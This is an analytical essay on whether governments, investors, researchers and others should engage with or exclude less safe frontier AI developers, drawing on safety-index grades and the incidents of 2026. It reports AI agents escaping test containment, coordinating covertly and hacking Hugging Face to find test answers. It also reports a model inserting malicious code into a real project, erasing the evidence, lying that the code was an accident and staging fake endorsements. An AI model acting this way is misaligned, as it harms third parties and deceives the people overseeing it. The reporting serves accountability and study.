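# Engaging or excluding less safe frontier AI developers when exclusion may cede the frontier

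## The choice, who makes it, and how developers' safety is compared

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Frontier developers differ in safety quality, meaning how well they test, secure, align and govern their models, as far as outsiders can judge. (Aligning a model means training it to pursue what its makers intend.) Anyone who deals with these developers, from a defence ministry to a job applicant, has to decide what to do about the less careful ones. In most industries the natural answer is to shut them out, as when an airline that distrusts one maker's engines buys another's. The choice is harder in frontier AI because the developers are racing one another. A developer that loses contracts, chips or staff may fall behind, and whoever overtakes it may be even less careful.

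Joe Benton faced this problem on the safety team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He left at the end of August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers across the industry who want to do right by the world and feel that their companies have trapped themselves in a race. In Benton's account, less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may be taking part in enormous harm if they carry on.

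Benton had to decide whether to keep working at Anthropic. If every researcher who shares his fears quit, Anthropic would either go on training models with a less worried safety team or slow down and leave the lead to a rival. If they all stayed, they would be lending their skill and reputations to a project that Benton thinks could leave humanity permanently disempowered. He left for a job inspecting AI developers, so he still deals with them, but from outside.

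*Engagement* means dealing with a developer (buying its models, investing in it, working there, evaluating its systems or coordinating with it) in the hope of improving its conduct or keeping a worse developer from leading. A customer who thinks a developer won't improve may still buy from it because the likely alternative leader is worse. *Conditional engagement* ends or shrinks if the developer fails to meet stated safety terms. For example, an investor may agree to fund the next round only after an outside audit. *Exclusion* means withholding contracts, capital, chips, staff, market access or membership from a developer. It can be partial, as when a government bars a developer from military work while its civil servants keep using the developer's chatbot.

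*Ceding the frontier* means losing the technical lead to a less careful developer, or losing influence over one that holds it. A government that breaks with a careless leading developer has ceded the frontier if that developer stays in the lead, even though no developer has overtaken another.

Some people conclude that choosers should engage, some that they should refuse, and some that the choice is a trap they can escape only through rules that bind every developer. Much of the disagreement is factual. People disagree about who gains when a developer loses out, how long the developer will keep its owners and its promises, which decisions anyone can later undo, and how much, if at all, one chooser's offer or refusal influences a developer.

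### The choosers

Eight kinds of people and organisations face the choice, and each holds something that a developer needs.

| Chooser | What it can give or withhold |
|---|---|
| Government buyers | Contracts, access to sensitive work, and the standing that comes with both |
| Regulators | Permission to release or sell a model |
| Chip exporters, and the governments that license them | Advanced processors and the equipment for making them |
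| Investors | Capital, and in some cases votes |
| Customers | Revenue |
| Researchers choosing an employer | Skill, reputation, and knowledge of how rivals work |
| Outside evaluators | Scrutiny, and the credibility that a good report lends |
| Rival developers | Membership of a coalition, shared standards, a promise to slow down if others do |

These powers will not necessarily be used against the less careful developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model in early 2026 because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it forfeited the contract. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has meanwhile committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints".

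Regulators have acted against leading developers too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. Fable 5 was the safeguarded successor to Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks on them without human guidance. According to the institute, officials were alarmed by what such systems could already do. Regulators who react to capability will tend to act against the leading developers first, however safe those developers are.

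Customers can unintentionally penalize developers for being careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains that competitors sometimes win business by advertising models that are more permissive about biology, where Anthropic blocks a good deal of legitimate work in order to stop weapons research. He said this in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also describes Anthropic's lobbying for controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a sacrifice made on principle, because industry partners it depends on oppose the controls. The lobbying may well hurt Anthropic, but the controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so the policy serves its interest as well as its stated aim. Investors will soon have to make their own choice about Anthropic, which has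 filed for a public share offering.

Outside evaluators have the least leverage. An evaluator that refuses to examine a developer learns nothing about it, and the developer can just as easily refuse to be examined. Companies still decide how much access groups like METR get, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for that work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business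 with the company it assesses.

Rival developers have so far offered restraint only conditionally. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Each company would act only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable conditions. According to Benton, companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability.

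As of December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with Gemini 4. Meta and xAI also build frontier systems in the United States. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from China and trail by some months. Mistral, in France, is the leading European developer.

### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

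Outsiders cannot directly observe how safe a developer is, so those deciding whether to engage one rely on comparisons others have made. Among the broadest is the AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey sent to the companies. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

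Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade for each domain within their expertise, weighting the domain's indicators as they saw fit rather than scoring them individually. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. In these averages, an A+ counts as 4.3, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
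|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

These are the grades on the institute's scorecard. Its text gives OpenAI a C+ at one point, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for that grade. The text also gives C- as the highest grade for existential safety, but no company on the scorecard scored that high.

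The gap between the top and bottom developers reflects differences in practice. Reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds, tiers of risk, a named officer responsible for it and outside review of its risk reports. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it tests for more kinds of danger and uses more outside testers. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to release decisions. They also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework.

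Six of the nine companies, however, fail the existential safety domain, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy, but ranked them above the rest for their research records and support of outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a company can offset a poor mark here with a good one for publishing its documents. Anthropic's overall score is 2.66, well above the 1.3 its D+ in this domain is worth.

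No company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps a person do serious harm, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Reviewers also worried about companies using models internally before anyone outside had examined them. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad use inside the company.

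### What the ranking measures

The five companies that answered the institute's survey all rank above the four that did not. This is partly because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, and it may also be because careless companies have less to report. But the institute concedes that it has trouble telling whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses too little about them. It also cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. It cannot assess how well companies protect their models' parameters from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

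How much this problem matters depends on which developers are being compared. The reviewers had plenty of direct evidence against xAI, so someone choosing between xAI and Anthropic can largely ignore it. A difference of 0.4 between DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, however, may mostly reflect paperwork.

Only the current-harms domain deals mainly with outcomes, and four of its nine indicators are benchmark scores. One reviewer said the domain was not fully representative, and the institute treats benchmark performance as a minimum. The leader, Anthropic, has a serious flaw in its record here too. The panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran. When journalists pressed Amodei on the company's possible role in one such strike, he conceded that he did not know how the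 military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not breach Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

The institute also takes a side in the debate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. At least one indicator reflects this position by giving companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. This indicator measures agreement with a policy more than how carefully a company develops AI.

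Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, even though their customers can add the safety controls their setting requires and anyone can scrutinise their models. The objection has some merit, because an index built around what a company does before and during release will undercount checks that happen elsewhere. But the reviewers marked Mistral down for having no published framework, weak results on safety benchmarks, and leaders who play down frontier risk, all of which a company can improve while still publishing its weights.

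Safety culture is harder to measure than any of this, and the institute admits that its focus on documents may undervalue it. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, the kind of document that earns a company marks for transparency. He resigned in October 2026, saying that the developers were not being nearly careful enough and that new rules would not help without a change of culture. Mowshowitz discusses the resignation in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He thinks Anthropic's culture is clearly better than OpenAI's but still falls far short of what the problem requires. Like much evidence about culture, this comes from only one departing insider and one well-connected observer, though both have seen more than the documents.

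### Incidents at the highest-ranked developers

The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Within two months, its two highest-ranked developers each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's case was larger. In July the company was testing its models on hard hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway, left one another messages when they were supposed to be working separately, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had directed them to do this. Most of the exercises they discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release,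 so the incident happened during internal use, which the index's reviewers had called under-examined. METR's investigators estimated that roughly 700 agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task) attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages.

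The timeline is better evidence of OpenAI's safety quality than the break-in itself. In late May, an internal team noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know of the message board, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on the 19th, staff connected it to the intrusion on the 20th, and the company disclosed this on the 21st. It called the episode a "warning shot", locked away the model and delayed some of its training runs.

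OpenAI also brought in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. They spent six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the missed signal in May was outside their scope.

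After searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems on three occasions. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case, which had occurred in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner had built the test in all four cases. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given the model access to the real internet. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate, including permission for employees to share confidential information.

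In a letter to Congress, Anthropic first gave a generous public interpretation of these events, calling them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later backed away from that interpretation. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what happened there. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says this was the institute's practice. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The models under test had been acting against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. The Record reports that when a member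 of the public spotted the code, the model erased the evidence, called the code an accident and arranged fake endorsements, timed to look like independent opinions.

The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one run among the other 79. So in similar exercises, the model from the developer ranked first behaved much worse than the model from the developer ranked second.

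This evidence does not justify reversing the ranking. All these tests ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions. The models were among the most capable in existence, and a weaker model might have tried the same things and failed. Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison. Anthropic found its fourth case because it was handing transcripts to an outside investigator, and a developer that never searches its transcripts has no incidents to report. The lack of such reports from xAI or DeepSeek is therefore not evidence that they are safer. Benton, who had worked at Anthropic until a few weeks before he wrote, thought luck was part of the reason the company had suffered nothing as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The incidents do show that a developer can earn a good grade for frameworks and transparency and still lose control of a model for days without noticing.

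### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Assessors can also judge safety quality from inside a company. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of the five lower-ranked companies in the index took part, so inside assessment has so far covered only developers that already disclose the most.

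In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer with the best safety grades, published a risk report on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used within the company. The Japanese outlet ITmedia noticed that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their makers' intentions, from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that if some misalignment does exist, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

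In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted most of the support for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

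This was a light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR says the company's comments changed none of its conclusions. If the veto had any effect, it would have made the review less critical, so the criticisms that remain are easier to believe.

If the risk is low because capability is limited, that reassurance will not last as capability grows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review, which covers the risks of AI that automates AI research, suggests that this may not take long. In the review, published in November, the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.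 Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders have little means of checking the figure.

### Safer than rivals, or safe enough

A developer can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe enough. Mowshowitz says of Anthropic that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The two judgements need different evidence. Comparing developers requires a measure that applies to all of them, which the AI Safety Index roughly provides. Judging a developer safe enough requires someone to state beforehand how much risk of which harm is tolerable, and then to show that the developer stays below that level. The index's reviewers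 found that companies' danger thresholds are rarely quantitative, so there is often no stated limit to judge them against.

Anthropic has made a similar point about its own models. In a passage that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), it explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Comparisons between companies have the same weakness, and they are also harder to make because each company publishes different evidence.

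Whether a chooser needs a relative or an absolute judgement of safety depends on the decision. A ministry that is going to buy a frontier model can use a ranking of developers. A researcher deciding whether to work for any frontier developer, or a regulator deciding whether anyone should release a given system, needs to know what is safe enough, and the best company's grade of C+ does not settle that.

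The value of choosing the safer developer also depends on the harm in question. Choosing Anthropic over xAI makes a large difference if the concern is sexual images of children or release decisions made without a procedure. The difference is small for the risk of losing control of systems more capable than people, on which Anthropic gets a D+ and xAI an F. One of the index's reviewers complained that some companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

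## The case for engaging less safe developers

People who favour dealing with an imperfect developer rarely defend everything it does. They argue that the world would be worse off if it lost its place to a rival, or if nobody who worried about safety had any dealings with it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever the chooser does.
2. Some developer will lead, and will have more influence than the rest over how things go.
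3. The developer in question is better than its likely replacement.
4. By engaging, the chooser keeps some say in what the developer does.
5. So the chooser should engage.

The main factual disagreements about engagement bear on different parts of this argument.

| Disagreement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Who gains when choosers exclude a developer | Premises 2 and 3: whether a rival takes the lead, and whether that rival is worse |
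| How long a developer keeps its owners and its promises | Premise 3 over time, since a better developer today may be a worse one in two years |
| Which choices the chooser can undo | The step to the conclusion, since engaging is a poor bet if the chooser can't stop once a premise turns out false |
| How much leverage each course gives | Premise 4 |
| Whether common rules could bind every developer | Premise 1 |

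### Would the race go on without them?

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of premise 1. He co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in early 2025 and is married to its president, and he is open about this conflict of interest. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he rejects the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like to go slower but none dares to do so alone. He thinks too many developers don't want to slow down at all, because some don't believe in the risks and some may not mind them. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire more of the people who want to be at the frontier.

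Karnofsky then imagines that everyone who shares his fears stays away from AI companies. He thinks progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would be working on it. He would welcome the delay but expects the withdrawal to do more harm than good. He considers the delay worth less than the influence people would give up to get it, though he does not quantify either.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the prisoner's dilemma fit the situation better around 2019 to 2021, when there were few serious developers and their leaders were all worried. Karnofsky said this was directionally true, though he doubted anyone would have used the extra time well. Developers who cared about the risks may have helped fill the field with others who don't, by showing how much was achievable.

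Karnofsky also said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or AI developers in China secretly wished they could slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, and Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The reply didn't commit Musk to anything, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. But together with the conditional offers of restraint from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the reply makes premise 1 look less secure than it did in 2025.

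Even if the race would go on, the value of staying in it depends on which rival would gain. When the rival is a Chinese developer, supporters of engagement usually have both political and technical fears. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Someone who also thinks that Chinese developers take fewer precautions will expect a Chinese lead to raise the risk of both accidents and lasting dictatorship. When the rival is another American company, the political fear mostly disappears, and the choice depends on how the companies compare on safety, measured for example by the share of staff who work on alignment.

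Both comparisons are weaker if every developer is likely to lose control of its most powerful systems, because changing who leads would then make little difference. The AI Safety Index's low grades for existential safety make this a serious problem for anyone who worries mainly about loss of control. It is less serious for people who worry more about dictatorship or criminals misusing models.

### A careful company at the frontier

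Anthropic's founders applied the argument to themselves. Dario Amodei explained in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders were not taking seriously the need to build the technology well. They stopped engaging with that developer but went on to build a competitor.

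Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that people worried about AI would want to compete mainly because safety research needs the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

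The July 2026 hacking incidents lend this argument some support, since weaker models might have revealed much less. But researchers can study a frontier model without building one, as METR and the UK AI Security Institute do, so the argument supports access to frontier models more directly than it supports another company building them. Anthropic's best reply is that developers decide how much access outsiders get.

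Anthropic concedes that safety research of this kind can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. For that reason, it used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for research instead of releasing it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay was roughly six months and that Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, nevertheless treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps the top priority for the company's first phase of work, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding.

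OpenAI had made much the same argument earlier. Its charter says it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AI turns out, and commits it to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI first. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and concluded that it was not careful enough. Any developer that believes itself careful can use this argument to justify racing, so outsiders should accept it only when they have independent evidence for premise 3.

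*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023), which Karnofsky wrote before he joined Anthropic, gives the careful company a more modest role. It lists a "successful, careful AI lab" as one of four interventions, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. Karnofsky calls this a playbook because he wants each intervention to help a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well, even if people neglect the other three.

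He thinks a careful company that is only moderately competitive could earn money for alignment work, give other developers practices to copy, and train people who later become influential in government or at other companies. If it had a lead of several months, it could use that time to have its own AI systems do huge amounts of safety research. He expects such a company to speed up AI development only a little, as long as it never releases anything more advanced than its rivals already have.

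Anthropic can hardly meet that last condition now that its models are among the strongest on sale, so Karnofsky's 2023 estimate of the harm from an extra competitor doesn't simply carry over to 2026. Even in 2023, he called the intervention the "trickiest and highest-downside" one on his list, because an AI company can do almost unlimited harm and anyone who helps it stay in the race has no failsafe way to judge whether its leaders will. Until its systems are truly dangerous, a company can always argue that it must move fast and raise money now in order to do good later.

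### Working inside an imperfect company

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that people in some jobs can reduce risk even if their employer is making things more dangerous overall. On this basis, it recommends technical safety research, some governance work, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security. The organisation updated the article in August 2024 and based it partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts.

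The review is much warier of other jobs at these companies, because most of them, from engineering to sales, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI, which gives everyone less time to deal with the risks. It generally advises against work whose main effect is to speed progress towards the most powerful systems while nobody knows how to make them safe. It allows exceptions, such as work at a company so much more responsible than its rivals that its success would reduce the danger. It tells readers to investigate a company's leaders for themselves and to be willing to leave, and warns that high pay makes leaving harder and that colleagues can change a person's views for bad reasons.

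The review also rejects the popular argument that a harmful job does no extra harm because someone else would take it. A company makes an offer to the candidate it expects to do the work best, and talent seems scarce, so an extra good engineer probably does speed up development. This is consistent with Karnofsky's view that AI would still arrive if worried people left, only slightly later. But it means that employees can't use premise 1 to excuse their own contribution.

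The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance but is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't regard the company's overall effect as decisive for whether to work there, because he knows safety-minded people at worse institutions whose work there still seems to him to do good.

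Carlsmith takes the objections to joining Anthropic seriously. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but thinks the world also needs to learn how to make frontier systems safe, since many proposed slowdowns are meant to allow time for that work. He worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent, and more or less accepts that he will add to the problem. His salary and shares could bias him, so he plans to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably. Critics charge that safety staff help shield their employers from criticism, and he published his reasons partly so that nobody would take his move as a full endorsement.

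The case for taking particular jobs applies to lower-ranked developers than Anthropic's founding argument does. Someone who hardens xAI's computers against theft may reduce risk even if xAI is worse than any likely replacement, because the value of that job does not depend on premise 3. The case for a general investment in xAI does depend on premise 3, and only DeepSeek and Mistral score lower than xAI on the AI Safety Index. An investor would therefore need some reason to think that one of them, rather than OpenAI or Google, would gain from xAI's decline.

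Outsiders can engage with careless companies too, if they ask for things that cost little. Open Philanthropy supported campaigns that pressed grocers and fast-food chains to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the companies agreed quickly to avoid bad publicity, and he put compliance at perhaps half or more. He regards this as the most successful programme the organisation had funded. He accepts that AI developers may be harder to move. A promise kept half the time would also offer little protection where one failure could be a catastrophe. The campaigners relied on the threat of protest, so their success supports engagement backed by pressure more than friendly engagement.

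### The race to the top

Under premise 4, engagement gives the chooser influence, and a company at the frontier may also influence its rivals. Amodei calls this the race to the top. A developer publicly adopts a responsible practice. Some job candidates choose that developer because of the practice, and customers and journalists may reward it too. Rivals adopt the practice to avoid losing out. Once several companies do it, regulators can require it of the rest. Amodei insists that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

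The mechanism works as long as rivals want the same recruits, even if they don't care about safety, so Karnofsky can doubt their motives and still expect them to copy Anthropic. Rivals with that motive will mostly copy what is easy to adopt. Karnofsky therefore wants Anthropic to do the difficult early work on a safety measure, find out what breaks, and give other companies a version they can adopt without falling behind. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training. It spread across the industry, though critics say this was because it made products more useful, and they doubt that it made them much safer.

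The best-known example of copying is the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer says what protections it will put in place if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, it seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Safety Framework over the following year. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index still had no such framework in mid-2026, so Amodei's claim to the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months is too strong.

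The timing fits the race to the top, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind may simply have responded to the same advocates and public mood as Anthropic. Karnofsky says that he, Christiano and METR worked out the idea in 2023 and promoted it because they sensed that AI companies wanted to look responsible. Anthropic's example probably still helped, since companies find it easier to copy something that already works elsewhere than to experiment. But it isn't clear that either company acted because it was losing recruits or customers, which is what distinguishes a race to the top from imitation.

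The policies had some effect. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's security team said it could not meet the new policy without more staff, and was given more. The policy also led the company to finish its defences against people who trick models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Lawmakers have borrowed from such documents too. But METR's original design allowed a developer that could not meet its own standard to carry on if rivals were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, as long as it was open about doing so. Many outsiders took the policies for promises to stop even if rivals did not, and were dismayed when companies later weakened them. The policies that spread in 2023 and 2024 were a way of organising safety work, and Karnofsky never meant them to make one company stop while others went on.

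The main evidence that recruits influence other developers is Amodei's account. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He names no practice or company, and he has an obvious interest in the story being believed. It is still plausible, because these companies compete hard for a small group of researchers. Customers are a less reliable influence, since Amodei complains that some prefer more permissive models.

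In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this dynamic but suspects it can mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so the companies they reject may get a false idea of what recruits care about. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. A useful safeguard still helps when a rival adopts it for a mistaken reason, though the rival may drop it after discovering the mistake.

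Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is running two races. It races towards superintelligence so that rivals will follow its example on safety, and rivals follow it in both. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that if a company can lead on safety from second place, or from a tie for first, it has less reason to push the frontier forward. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so getting rivals to match them does little to make up for speeding everyone up.

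The historical record supports Mowshowitz on this point. The best-known success of the race to the top came when Anthropic was behind, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model when Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023. A company that aims for second place may slip to fifth, where it would attract fewer researchers and less attention from rivals. That risk is a reason to stay near the front, but Anthropic needs a further argument for being at the front. Nobody has measured how much influence a company loses by being second or how much a leader speeds up the rest.

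### When supporters say they would stop

Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". In 2023 Anthropic said that if safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, it would gather evidence, sound the alarm and try to get the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous systems. If the problem looked nearly that hard, it might instead work on safety research and on halting progress in the meantime. However, it warned that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and that signs of the worst cases might be sudden and hard to spot.

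That warning makes the promise difficult to rely on. Anthropic would stop if it saw strong enough evidence of danger, but METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect that evidence. Anthropic has not said what finding would change its mind, or who outside the company could decide that such a finding had been made.

Karnofsky is more specific, though he speaks only for himself. He told 80,000 Hours that no level of capability alone would make him pause. He would want no further part in development if an AI system could do unlimited harm and also showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the system might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody could tell, his decision would depend on whether announcing a pause would lead governments to act or rivals to stop, or whether they would laugh and carry on.

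The result of this last test depends heavily on premise 1. Someone convinced that rivals will never slow down will conclude, in every uncertain case, that stopping achieves nothing. Most cases will probably be uncertain, since Anthropic expects the signs to be hard to read. Anyone who wants their engagement to be conditional in practice would need to set some of the conditions beforehand and base them on the developer's conduct rather than on a guess about its rivals.

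This is easier for individuals than for companies. Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to publish before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but otherwise he can write what he likes as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He says that if he can't do the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

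## The case for exclusion and refusal

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September, within months of joining, saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

Some advocates of exclusion refuse every frontier developer, some would exclude only the worst, and some support one careful developer and shun the rest. All three groups would probably avoid xAI, so they can sound alike, but they disagree about Anthropic and rely on different facts.

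### Which developers to refuse

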